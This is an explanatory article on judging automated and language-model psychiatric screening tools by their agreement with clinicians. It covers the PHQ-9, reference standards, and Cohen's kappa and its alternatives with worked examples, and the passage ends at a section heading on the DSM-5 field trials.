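# Judging automated psychiatric screening by its agreement with clinicians: Cohen's kappa and the limits of human labels

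## What is a psychiatric screening tool checked against?

A psychiatric screening tool is a questionnaire, short interview or computer program that identifies people who may have a mental disorder, so that a professional can examine them more closely. The familiar ones are paper forms. Newer ones use software, now often a language model, to analyze a transcript, messages or a voice recording and estimate whether the person has a disorder such as depression, or how severe the symptoms are. To find out whether a tool works, researchers compare its output with a result they trust more. For many physical illnesses that result can come from a laboratory test, but in psychiatry it nearly always comes from another person's judgment, and clinicians do not always agree.

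### Screening, diagnosis and severity

Screening, diagnosis and severity rating are separate tasks, though a single form can be used for all three. The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) is one such form. It is the most commonly used depression screening tool in general practice, according to *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021). It has nine questions, one for each symptom of major depression in the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's handbook. Patients mark how often each symptom has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so totals run from 0 to 27.

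A general practice screens for depression by giving the form to patients not yet identified as depressed and arranging a fuller assessment for everyone who scores 10 or more. In diagnosis, a clinician decides whether a particular patient has major depression. Under the rules in *The PHQ-9* (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, 2001), the patient must have had at least five of the form's symptoms on more than half the days, including low mood or loss of pleasure. Thoughts of death or self-harm count if they occur at all. The clinician must then rule out a physical cause, normal bereavement and a past manic episode. Severity rating uses the total score, with 5, 10, 15 and 20 marking the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. A doctor might see a patient's total fall from 21 to 12 over a course of treatment.

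A patient can screen positive for depression without having a depressive disorder. Mental health professionals who did not know the screening scores interviewed 580 of the patients in Kroenke and colleagues' study by telephone. Of the 103 who had screened positive, with a score of 10 or more, 36 had major depression, 34 had a depressive disorder with fewer symptoms, and 33 had no depressive disorder.

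### The human instruments

Self-report questionnaires like the PHQ-9 cost little and need no clinician, but they record only what people report about themselves. Clinician rating scales, such as the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, require a clinician to talk with the patient and score each symptom.

Diagnostic interviews differ in how much they leave to the interviewer. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-9 depression screening tool*, liken semi-structured interviews to guided conversations in which the interviewer asks standard questions, may add others, and judges whether each symptom is present. The Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID) is semi-structured despite its name. It usually takes 45 to 90 minutes and requires an interviewer with clinical knowledge. Someone without clinical training can conduct a fully structured interview by reading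 the script word for word, without extra probes. The Mini International Neuropsychiatric Interview (MINI) is a short, fully structured interview that its designers deliberately made overinclusive.

Clinicians rarely use standardized interviews in routine practice, according to *DSM Developers Employ Strategies to Strengthen Diagnostic Reliability*, a 2012 article in Psychiatric News. Instead, they use unstructured clinical judgment, which means they ask what seems relevant, consult the records and perhaps the family, and reach a conclusion.

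### Why the standard is itself a judgment

Laboratory tests cannot settle most psychiatric diagnoses. *Validated metabolomic biomarkers in psychiatric disorders* explains that doctors order scans and blood, urine and drug tests to exclude physical causes. The diagnosis then depends on the interview and the clinician's examination of the patient's mental state. *Is justice served by reliance on ICD and DSM classifications* quotes Thomas Insel, who complained as director of the US National Institute of Mental Health that DSM diagnoses, unlike the definitions of lymphoma or AIDS, reflected "a consensus about clusters of clinical symptoms".

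The American psychiatrists Eli Robins and Samuel Guze, whose work in St. Louis shaped modern diagnostic criteria, counted laboratory data among five kinds of evidence that could validate a diagnosis. They also acknowledged that psychiatry generally had no such data, according to *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* (Surís, Holliday and North, 2016). In October 2026, *Transdiagnostic Biomarkers of Psychopathology* still called the DSM and the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD) descriptive systems that draw on what patients report and what observers see.

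Researchers call the diagnosis or rating against which they score a tool the reference standard, whether or not it is correct. The same interview can be the reference standard in one study and the tool being tested in another. Of the 100 PHQ-9 studies that Negeri and colleagues pooled, 44 used the SCID as the reference standard. Shabani, Masoumian and colleagues (2021) tested the SCID itself in *Psychometric properties of Structured Clinical Interview for DSM‐5 Disorders*. Doctoral students in clinical psychology used it to interview patients at three psychiatric centres in Tehran. The researchers scored the results for 245 patients against the diagnosis that a supervising psychiatrist had entered in the file, which they called the gold standard. When student and psychiatrist disagreed, there was no further measurement to show which of them was right.

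### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Suppose that 1,000 people fill in the PHQ-9 and then sit a semi-structured interview, and that the interviewers find major depression in 100 of them. The prevalence, meaning the share of the people tested who have the disorder, is then 10%, which is also the overall figure among the 44,503 participants in Negeri and colleagues' data. With a cut-off of 10 points, their estimates of the questionnaire's accuracy give these counts:

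| | Interview: major depression | Interview: no major depression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 score of 10 or more | 85 | 135 | 220 |
| PHQ-9 score below 10 | 15 | 765 | 780 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disorder whom the test flags, here 85 of 100, or 85%. Specificity is the share of people without the disorder whom the test clears, here 765 of 900, also 85%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disorder, here 85 of 220, or only 39%. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared people without the disorder, here 98%.

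Predictive values change with prevalence even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. With the same questionnaire and cut-off, the positive predictive value is 23% where 5% of people are depressed and 65% where 25% are. If a tool performs well in a clinic where many people are depressed, a larger share of its positive results will therefore be false in the general public. Lowering the cut-off to 5 points raises sensitivity to 98% but reduces specificity to 53%, while raising it to 15 gives 52% sensitivity and 96% specificity.

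The figures also depend on how the reference diagnosis was made. At the usual cut-off, the PHQ-9's sensitivity was 64% when the reference standard was a fully structured interview and 74% when it was the MINI. Specificity changed little. Negeri and colleagues attribute the drop in sensitivity to these interviews producing a substantial number of false positive diagnoses compared with semi-structured ones. People with a false positive diagnosis may well score low on the PHQ-9, and those who do are counted as cases it missed. The sensitivity figures for each type of interview come from different studies of different people, so the type of interview may not account for the whole gap. But earlier research that controlled for such differences found the same surplus of diagnoses.

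### Reliability and validity

Robins and Guze insisted on both reliability and validity, which Surís and colleagues define. Reliability is the likelihood that different clinicians arrive at the same diagnosis. A diagnosis is valid if it captures the coherent syndrome it is supposed to capture. For a single tool or rater, validity means that the rating matches the patient's actual condition.

A diagnostic interview can be reliable without being valid. Levis and colleagues report that researchers consider fully structured interviews potentially more reliable than semi-structured ones but possibly less valid. A fixed script leaves interviewers little room to differ, but also no room to notice that a respondent has misunderstood a question. Raters can even agree completely and all be wrong. For example, two doctors who diagnosed depression in every grieving widow would always agree on these patients,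 although the rules tell them to exclude normal bereavement.

Around 1970, a joint American and British study investigated why New York hospitals admitted so many more people with schizophrenia than London hospitals did. It found that the doctors' diagnostic habits differed more than the patients did. London doctors would have given many of New York's schizophrenia patients a different diagnosis, manic-depressive illness. Doctors within each city could have agreed with each other on every such patient even though one city's diagnoses were wrong.

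In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) asked 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to diagnose written cases. The researchers had written the first case to meet the ICD's criteria for schizophrenia. Of the doctors who read it, 37% chose schizophrenia and 41% chose obsessive–compulsive disorder. If two of these doctors were picked at random, there would be about a 14% chance that both had chosen schizophrenia and about a 17% chance that both had chosen obsessive–compulsive disorder, so two doctors who agreed were more likely to have agreed on obsessive–compulsive disorder than on the reference diagnosis. The researchers reached their reference diagnoses by consensus and had senior psychiatrists review them independently, but they still describe them as points of comparison "rather than a definitive ground truth".

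Disagreement between clinicians is more informative than agreement. If one clinician finds major depression in a patient and another finds none, at least one of them is wrong. Poor reliability therefore limits how valid a set of diagnoses can be, but diagnoses can be reliable without being valid.

### Two ways to measure reliability

In one design, which measures inter-rater reliability, several raters judge the same recorded interview, written case, or conversation that one of them conducts while another sits in. In the other, which measures test-retest reliability, two clinicians interview the same patient separately, usually some days apart. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) used the second design to test the manual's fifth edition.

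The second design is the harder test. Helena Kraemer, a consultant to the group that prepared that edition, told Psychiatric News that clinicians interpret the same information differently and that patients present differently from one day to the next. Raters who share a recording are exposed only to the first source of noise, and because they do not conduct the interviews, differences in their interviewing skill do not affect agreement. Earlier trials of the manual had also made agreement easier by using expert raters and comparing people who were plainly ill with people who were plainly well. This left out the ambiguous cases in between, where most diagnostic errors occur.

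Shabani and colleagues used both designs to test the SCID. When two interviewers sat in the same room and only one asked the questions, their results for depressive disorders had a correlation of 0.95. When an interviewer saw 113 of the patients again after 7 to 10 days, the correlation between the first and second results was 0.40. Part of that drop may reflect real change, since many of the patients were in hospital and under treatment. Even so, the first figure alone would greatly overstate how repeatable a SCID diagnosis of depression is.

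### What an automated screener takes in and puts out

A language model takes in text, such as an interview transcript or a set of messages or posts, often with instructions that give the diagnostic criteria or the scoring rules of a scale. It returns a label (depressed or not), a total score, or a score for each symptom, sometimes with a written justification. Other systems work from sound. *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health* (Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout, 2026) reviews 68 studies of these systems, 56 of them on depression. In most, participants performed a set task, such as reading a passage aloud or describing a picture, and software extracted features such as pitch, loudness and the length of pauses, along with many others that have no plain-language meaning.

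The input limits what a validation result can prove. In one of the reviewed studies, a picture-description task predicted loneliness, but free storytelling by the same participants did not. In another, a voice-only model did modestly better than the baseline among unselected patients and improved substantially only when the researchers limited the sample to people at the extremes of a distress scale. The same kind of selection inflated results in the early trials of the DSM.

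Uy and colleagues found that 45 of the 68 studies used a diagnostic interview or a clinician rating scale as the reference standard, and 20 used self-report scales alone. A model trained on self-report learns to predict what people would tick on a form, and a clinician may not confirm the result. In Kroenke's sample, interviewers did not find major depression in about two thirds of the patients who had screened positive.

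### The two comparisons

One way researchers judge an automated screening tool is to score it against a reference standard, using sensitivity and specificity if the output is yes or no. The scores are easy to read, but this method counts every disagreement with the standard as the tool's error, even when the standard is wrong.

The second is to ask whether the model agrees with clinicians as well as clinicians agree with one another. In Boberg and colleagues' survey, two doctors who read the same case gave the same diagnosis about 55% of the time, so a model that matches a doctor's diagnosis in 55% of cases does about as well as a second doctor would. Raw percentages can mislead, because a tool that flagged nobody would match the interview in 900 of the 1,000 cases in the table above, more than the 850 that the PHQ-9 matches. Most studies therefore report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement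 beyond what would be expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each rating.

The second comparison is fair only if the humans and the model do the same task. If a model and a clinician both rate a transcript, their agreement should be compared with the agreement between two clinicians who both read it. Clinicians who interview a patient on different days agree less, so using their figures instead would make the model look better than it is.

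## How is Cohen's kappa calculated, and why does it depend on how common the disorder is?

The American psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa (κ) in 1960 to correct two raters' agreement for the amount expected by chance, given how often each rater makes the diagnosis. That amount depends on how common the disorder is, so the same two clinicians can have a high kappa in a hospital and a low one in the general population.

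### A worked example

Suppose that two clinicians, A and B, read the same 200 interview transcripts and decide whether each patient is depressed.

| | B: depressed | B: not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: depressed | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| A: not depressed | 15 | 120 | 135 |
| Total | 55 | 145 | 200 |

They agree on 40 + 120 = 160 patients, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.80. Clinician A diagnoses depression in 32.5% of the patients and B in 27.5%. If both kept to these rates but assigned the diagnoses at random, they would both say yes to 0.325 × 0.275 = 8.9% of patients and both say no to 0.675 × 0.725 = 48.9%. The expected agreement, pₑ, is the sum of the two, about 0.579. Kappa is then

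κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.80 − 0.579) / (1 − 0.579) ≈ 0.53

The clinicians would agree on about 116 of the 200 patients by chance. By reading the transcripts, they could add up to 84 more agreements, and they added 44.

Kappa is 1 when the raters agree on everyone, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. However, Bland advises in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a section of a medical statistics textbook, that only values between 0 and 1 have a useful meaning.

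The correction matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the tool that flagged nobody matched the interview in 900 cases, but all 900 matches would be expected by chance, so its kappa is 0. The PHQ-9 matched the interview in 850 cases, of which only 724 would be expected by chance, so its kappa is 0.46.

Kappa also has a more clinical interpretation. *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability* (Kraemer, 1979) showed that kappa is how much a yes from one rater, rather than a no, raises the probability that another rater will say yes. In the worked example, B diagnoses depression in 62% of the patients whom A diagnosed and in 11% of those whom A cleared, a gap of about 50 percentage points. If we start from B's verdicts instead, the gap is 55 points. Kappa lies between the two, and all three figures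 are equal when both raters say yes equally often.

### The confidence interval

A kappa from 200 patients is an estimate, and other patients from the same clinic would give a somewhat different value. Bland gives an approximate standard error for a sample of n patients:

SE = √[pₒ(1 − pₒ) / n] / (1 − pₑ)

In the example, √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200) is 0.028, and dividing by 0.421 gives a standard error of 0.067. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 0.39 to 0.66. That is a wide range, even though the study's 200 patients are more than many studies in this field include. With 50 patients and the same proportions, the interval would run from 0.26 to 0.79. Researchers would need about 1,400 patients to estimate kappa to within 0.05.

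The interval accounts only for chance variation in which patients entered the study. It doesn't account for the choice of raters, so another pair of clinicians could have a kappa well outside it.

### Ordered scores and weighted kappa

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike. If one clinician rates a patient's depression as mild, a colleague who calls it moderate counts as just as far off as one who calls it severe. Cohen published a weighted version in 1968 that gives each kind of disagreement a weight, usually one that grows with the distance between the categories:

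weighted κ = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / weighted disagreement expected by chance)

In an example from *Cohen's Kappa*, a set of University of York lecture notes, a general practitioner and a health visitor each rated the physical health of 366 people as poor, fair, good or excellent. They chose the same category for 162 people, or 44%, and unweighted kappa was only 0.13. But 176 of the 204 disagreements were by a single step. Linear weights count each disagreement by its number of steps, which gives a total of 233, against about 302 expected by chance, and a kappa of 0.23. Quadratic weights square the number of steps and give a kappa of 0.35.

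All three calculations use the same ratings, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the researchers name their weights. The lecture notes recommend choosing the weights before seeing the data, but suggest that most people probably use whatever their software offers. Merging categories also changes the result. Combining poor with fair and good with excellent raises the unweighted kappa in this example from 0.13 to 0.31. A kappa for "depressed or not" is therefore not comparable with one for five levels of severity.

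### Related statistics

Most alternatives to Cohen's kappa keep its formula but estimate chance agreement differently. Scott's pi, from 1955, treats the two raters as interchangeable by using the average of their yes-rates for both. In the example of 200 patients, the average is 30%, the expected agreement is 0.58 and Scott's pi is 0.52. The intraclass kappa of the DSM-5 field trials is Scott's pi under another name, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*.

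Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two raters. For each case, it uses the share of rater pairs who agree. In Bland's example, ten analysts watched videos of families and labeled 40 statements as made in the role of adult, parent or child, with a kappa of 0.43. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, points out that Fleiss' kappa, despite its name, extends Scott's pi and not Cohen's kappa.

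Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of raters, with missing data, and with categories, ordered scores or numbers. For two raters who have each given every patient a yes or a no, it is almost identical to Scott's pi.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures agreement on numerical scores, such as PHQ-9 totals. It divides the variance between patients by the total variance, which also includes the raters' errors. If patients' true scores have a standard deviation of 6 points and the raters' errors one of 3, the ICC is 36 / (36 + 9) = 0.80. If the patients are more alike, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the same rater errors give an ICC of only 9 / (9 + 9) = 0.50. Kappa behaves in a similar way because in large samples it is practically the same thing as an ICC computed on categories, as Fleiss, Nee and Landis (1979)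 showed in *Large sample variance of kappa*.

The Matthews correlation, popular in machine learning, is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to yes-or-no ratings coded as 1 and 0. It equals Cohen's kappa when both raters say yes equally often, and in the example it is also 0.53.

Gwet's AC1 differs most from kappa. Gwet assumes that raters guess only on the cases they are unsure of, so chance agreement is smaller than Cohen's formula implies, especially when nearly everyone gets the same rating. Gwet estimates chance agreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the average yes-rate. In the example, this gives a chance agreement of 0.42 instead of 0.58, and an AC1 of 0.66.

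### What counts as a good kappa?

Many papers describe kappa values in words, using a scale from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). Joseph Fleiss published a simpler scale in a 1981 textbook.

| Landis and Koch | | Fleiss | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | Below 0.40 | Poor |
| 0–0.20 | Slight | 0.40–0.75 | Fair to good |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair | Above 0.75 | Excellent |
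| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate | | |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial | | |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect | | |

Neither scale is based on evidence about how patients fare at different levels of agreement between clinicians. Landis and Koch called their divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example. In it, two neurologists sorted patient records from Winnipeg and New Orleans by how likely multiple sclerosis was. They chose the same category for 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients, giving kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30, both "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale. The labels have since spread to every field that uses kappa, and psychiatrists still disagree about how low a value their field should accept.

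Bland thinks that what counts as good agreement depends on what the rating is for, and that such scales are little help in judging what the agreement means clinically. The scales can also suggest more certainty than the data support. For example, the confidence interval for the 200 patients, 0.39 to 0.66, runs from "fair" to "substantial".

### Why kappa falls when the disorder is rare

To see how prevalence affects kappa, suppose two raters have the same sensitivity (Se) and the same specificity (Sp). Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that when one misjudges a patient, the other is no more likely than usual to do so. Let π be the prevalence.

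1. Each rater flags a share p = πSe + (1 − π)(1 − Sp) of the people. The first term is the correct flags and the second the false alarms.
2. Both raters flag the same person in a share πSe² + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)² of cases.
3. Chance would give p². Subtracting this from step 2 leaves π(1 − π)(Se + Sp − 1)². The share of people whom both raters clear exceeds chance by the same amount, so pₒ − pₑ is twice this figure.
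4. The expected agreement is p² + (1 − p)², so 1 − pₑ = 2p(1 − p).
5. Dividing step 3 by step 4 gives kappa:

κ = π(1 − π)(Se + Sp − 1)² / [p(1 − p)]

Kraemer gave this formula in 1979 in slightly different notation. For raters who are right 90% of the time about people with the disorder and people without it, the results per 1,000 people are as follows:

| Prevalence | Flagged by A | Flagged by both A and B | Raw agreement | κ | AC1 |
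|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 410 | 82% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 25% | 300 | 210 | 82% | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 180 | 90 | 82% | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| 5% | 140 | 50 | 82% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 2% | 116 | 26 | 82% | 0.12 | 0.77 |

The raters' skill and their 82% agreement are the same in every row, but their kappa falls from "substantial" to "slight" on Landis and Koch's scale.

The third column shows why. When half the people have the disorder, most of A's flags are correct, and B usually flags the same people. At a prevalence of 2%, 20 of the 1,000 people have it. Clinician A flags 18 of them, along with 98 healthy people. Clinician B also flags 98 healthy people, but mostly different ones, because the two clinicians' errors are independent. As a result, B flags fewer than a quarter of the people A flags.

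A study's kappa is therefore specific to the population the researchers measured it in. Bland warns that if a rare condition is more common in the study sample than in the population, kappa will be higher in the study than in ordinary use. Validation studies of screening tools often recruit extra people with the condition because a random sample would contain so few. At a prevalence of 2%, a random sample of 200 people would contain four cases on average.

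Real raters do not fit the model exactly. If their sensitivity and specificity differ, kappa does not peak at a prevalence of 50%. With 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity, for example, it peaks at 0.38 when prevalence is about 31%. The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful, as *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* cautions. Two clinicians may both miss a patient who hides symptoms well, and such shared errors raise kappa above the value the formula predicts.

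Not all disorders divide people neatly into those who have them and those who do not. Depression, for example, may well vary by degree, as blood pressure does. Kraemer considered a condition of this kind, with a diagnosis for everyone above a cut-off. If numerical ratings of the condition have an ICC of 0.70, which researchers usually regard as acceptable, a yes-or-no diagnosis based on them can have a kappa of at most 0.49. Kappa can reach 0.49 only if half the people fall on each side of the cut-off, and it is lower if few people reach the cut-off. Agreement is lost on people near the cut-off, because a small difference in their scores changes the diagnosis.

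### The two paradoxes

In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two results that many users of kappa find absurd. One is that raters can agree on nearly every case and still have a low kappa, because nearly every case falls into the same category. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example from veterinary medicine, in which two examiners recorded "breeding yes" or "breeding no" for 60 eyes. They agreed on 53 eyes, or 88%, but 52 of these were "yes" and only one was "no", and kappa was 0.18. If they had instead agreed on "yes" for 27 eyes and "no" for 26, with the same seven disagreements, kappa would have been 0.77.

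Gwet gives a more extreme case, in which two raters agree on 118 of 125 people (94%), yet Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi are both slightly below zero. All 118 agreements are on the common category. One rater put two people in the rare category and the other put five there, with no overlap. Gwet considers the negative values contrary to intuition, but if the purpose of the rating is to find the rare cases, there is no evidence in these data that the raters can do it.

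The other paradox is that, with the same amount of agreement, kappa can be higher when raters say yes at different rates. Suppose that two clinicians, A and B, work on a ward where depression is common. Both say yes to 90 of 200 patients, both say no to 30, and they disagree on 80. If the disagreements split evenly, each clinician diagnoses 130 patients and kappa is 0.12. If A says yes and B says no in all 80 cases, A diagnoses 170 patients and B only 90, and kappa rises to 0.25, although they still agree on 120 patients. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves that this is a general property of the statistic.

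Two indices described by Xie (2013) separate these effects. The prevalence index (PI) is the number of patients to whom both raters say yes minus the number to whom both say no, divided by the total. The bias index (BI) is the number to whom only A says yes minus the number to whom only B does, again divided by the total. In terms of these indices,

κ = (2pₒ − 1 − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

For a given raw agreement, kappa is lower when the split between yes and no ratings is more lopsided, and higher when the raters' yes-rates differ more.

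The rise makes some sense. When all the disagreements go one way, A diagnoses everyone B diagnoses, plus 80 others. The two may rank the patients in much the same order but use different thresholds for diagnosis, which is easier to correct than random disagreement. Kappa is also limited when two raters diagnose patients at different rates. If A diagnoses 170 patients and B only 90, they must disagree on at least 80, so their kappa can be at most 0.25.

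That ceiling matters for screening tools because they are designed to flag more people than have the disorder. In the example of 1,000 people, the PHQ-9 flagged 220 and the interviewers diagnosed 100, so kappa could not have exceeded 0.57 even if the questionnaire had caught every case. Raising the cut-off from 10 to 15 points brings the two totals closer together, and kappa rises from 0.46 to 0.51. But choosing the cut-off with the higher kappa would mean missing almost half of the people with depression.

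### Proposed repairs

The simplest fix is the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which sets chance agreement at one half. For two categories, it equals 2pₒ − 1. In the prevalence table above, it would be 0.64 in every row because raw agreement never changes. But PABAK is just raw agreement on a different scale, so it brings back the problem Cohen set out to solve. The tool that flagged nobody has a higher PABAK (0.80) than the PHQ-9 (0.70).

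AC1 has the same fault. It is 0.89 for the tool that flagged nobody and 0.79 for the PHQ-9. In the prevalence table, AC1 rises as the disorder becomes rarer, although the raters' flags match less often. *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) traces this to Gwet's estimate of chance agreement, 2p(1 − p). For two raters who each say yes at rate p, this is the probability that they would disagree by chance, and it shrinks as one category becomes more common than the other. In one of the paper's examples, two raters each say yes to 90% of cases and never say no to the same one. They still agree on 80% of cases, the lowest figure possible at those rates, which gives a kappa of −0.11 and an AC1 of 0.76.

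Gwet argues that agreement between raters who are certain of their answers should not count as luck merely because most of the answers are the same. This is a fair objection to Cohen's formula, which assumes that every rating could have been random. But Gwet has to estimate how often raters guess from how evenly they divide people between the categories. An even split may only mean that half the patients are ill, and an uneven split does not show that the raters weren't guessing.

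AC1 has still spread in psychiatry. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-authored, compared the two statistics on personality disorder diagnoses in 67 patients. Vach and Gerke credit the study with helping to make AC1 popular, but object to its use of Landis and Koch's labels for AC1. Those labels were meant for kappa, and AC1 is nearly always higher than kappa.

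As a remedy, Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting agreement on yes and agreement on no separately. Positive agreement is twice the number of people both raters label yes, divided by the sum of the two raters' yes totals. For the 200 patients, it is 80 / 120, or 67%, and negative agreement, calculated the same way from the no labels, is 86%. For the equally good raters at a prevalence of 2%, positive agreement is 22% and negative agreement is 90%. The tool that flagged nobody has a positive agreement of zero. These figures are not corrected for chance, but they show which of the two verdicts is unreliable.

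### The case for leaving kappa alone

Some statisticians think kappa does not need correcting. Kraemer gives the example of a diagnosis with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity for a disorder that 5% of people have. Kraemer doubted that any medical procedure was more accurate than that, yet its kappa is only 0.45. The figure is low because of the disorder's rarity, not because the raters were careless, and it may be close to the best anyone could achieve in that population. When few people have a disorder, a single assessment does not distinguish them well from everyone else. Researchers have to compensate with larger samples or several assessments of each person, and Kraemer did not suggest adjusting kappa upward instead.

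Werner Vach argued in a 2005 paper that kappa's dependence on prevalence "does not matter". In a later paper, he and Gerke argued that any reasonable measure of agreement must account for both the agreement rate and the prevalence, because 80% agreement is respectable when half the ratings are positive but is the worst possible result when 90% are.

This defence is convincing when readers want to know how far to trust a positive result. At a prevalence of 2%, a second rater confirms only 22% of the first rater's flags, and a kappa of 0.12 is a better warning of this than 82% agreement or an AC1 of 0.77. The defence does not help with comparisons between studies. If kappa is 0.39 between a model and a clinician in a general practice, and 0.64 between two clinicians in a psychiatric hospital, the whole gap could come from prevalence. Readers can check this only if the researchers publish all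 four cells of the table, or at least the raw agreement and each rater's yes-rate.

### Three statistics for the same ratings

*AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews* (Gülegen, Haaf and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Charité hospital in Berlin, reported raw agreement, kappa and AC1 side by side. The study tested software that transcribes an interview and uses the language model GPT-4 to write the psychiatric report. The company that makes the software funded the study. Nurses, junior doctors and volunteers played the patients in six simulated interviews, and after each one the interviewer also wrote a report. Two psychiatrically trained raters independently checked the twelve reports for 209 yes-or-no items, such as whether the report recorded cocaine use or visual hallucinations.

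Averaged over the items, the raters' raw agreement was 0.96, AC1 was 0.93 and kappa was 0.80. If Landis and Koch's labels were applied to both coefficients, the same ratings would be "almost perfect" by AC1 but only "substantial" by kappa. The average item was present in 24% of the ratings, and many must have been much rarer. If one rater finds an item in one of 12 reports and the other finds it in none, they agree on 92% of the reports and AC1 is 0.91, but kappa is 0. A few items like this can lower the average kappa while hardly affecting the other two figures. Kappa varied far more from item to item, with a standard deviation of 0.33 against 0.12 for AC1. If all the ratings had gone into a single table with the same raw agreement and yes-rate, kappa would have been about 0.89.

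All three statistics measure how well two raters agreed on what the reports contained, not how well the software agreed with clinicians or whether the reports were right. To check whether the reports were right, Gülegen and colleagues compared each one with the recording of the interview. The interviewers' reports were correct on 94% of items and the software's on 78%. On average, the software left out 33.5 items per interview that the recording supported, while the interviewers left out 6.3. In one case, the software listed hallucinations that the interviewer's report did not mention. If both raters noted that the software's report included hallucinations, that counted as an agreement, whether or not the patient had described any.

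## How often do clinicians agree on a psychiatric diagnosis?

For major depression, published kappas between clinicians range from below 0.3 to above 0.7. Clinicians agree more on some disorders than others, and their agreement also depends on how researchers set up the comparison.

### From loose descriptions to explicit criteria

Before 1980, the DSM described each disorder in general terms and left clinicians to judge which patients fit. Nemeroff, Weinberger and colleagues (2013) recall in *DSM-5* that people often said then that a patient's diagnosis depended mainly on where the psychiatrist had trained. Psychoanalytic programs taught doctors to read symptoms as signs of hidden psychological mechanisms. Doctors from more biological programs often reached quite different diagnoses.

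In 1974 the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer and the statistician Joseph Fleiss re-analyzed earlier studies of diagnostic reliability. Boberg and colleagues list the kappas from this re-analysis as 0.57 for schizophrenia, 0.45 for anxiety and 0.41 for affective disorders, the group that includes depression and mania. Spitzer and Fleiss considered only kappas above 0.7 satisfactory, and concluded that the reliability of psychiatric diagnosis "is not good".

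The manual's third edition, DSM-III, appeared in 1980 and gave explicit criteria for each disorder. Spitzer and Janet Williams ran its field trial in ordinary clinics. Two thirds of the patients had separate interviews with two clinicians. For the rest, one clinician conducted an interview and both rated it. Among patients interviewed separately, the overall kappa was 0.66 for the main clinical disorders, which excluded personality disorders.

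Few researchers tested reliability in clinical practice after that, and many psychiatrists assumed, on thin evidence, that explicit criteria had largely solved the problem. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* notes that many of the DSM-III diagnoses had fewer than six patients, and that the kappas came without confidence intervals. Four of the kappas were a perfect 1.00, each based on three cases or fewer. The clinicians had also chosen which of their patients to include.

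The trials of the fourth edition, DSM-IV, instead aimed to find out how new criteria would change the number of people diagnosed. Researchers used structured interviews with carefully selected patients. When they measured reliability, they often had two clinicians watch the same videotape.

### How the DSM-5 field trials worked

For the fifth edition, the American Psychiatric Association wanted to know how well clinicians would agree in everyday work. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (2013) describes the design. Seven centres for adults and four for children took part, with 279 clinicians from several professions and 2,246 patients, of whom over 86% had two interviews. The clinicians received only the kind of training in the new criteria that any clinician could get after publication. Each centre tested a handful of diagnoses, as follows:

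1. Staff filled in a form for every patient who came to the clinic, noting current DSM-IV diagnoses and any symptoms that suggested one of the proposed new disorders.
2. A coordinator sorted the patients who were willing to take part into groups, one for each diagnosis under test and one for everything else. Patients who fitted several groups went into the rarest.
3. The researchers drew patients from every group, so that people with rare disorders made up more of the sample than of the clinic.
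4. Two randomly assigned clinicians, who did not know the patient's earlier diagnoses, held separate interviews between four hours and two weeks apart. They asked questions as they normally would, then completed a computerized checklist of criteria.
5. The researchers calculated an intraclass kappa for each diagnosis, giving each group a weight that matched its share of the clinic's patients.

The third step greatly reduced the number of patients needed. If 5% of patients have a disorder, a simple random sample would need about 560 people to bring the standard error of kappa below 0.1. Drawing about 50 patients from each group achieves the same precision. The weights then correct for the oversampling, so the kappas apply to the clinic's usual mix of patients. In Houston, for example, 47% of the clinic's patients qualified for the post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) group, but only 18% of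 the sample came from it.

The researchers chose the interval between interviews so that the second diagnosis would be independent of the first but few patients would fall ill or recover in the meantime. They included people with several disorders or an unclear clinical picture, whom many earlier trials had excluded.

### What the trials found

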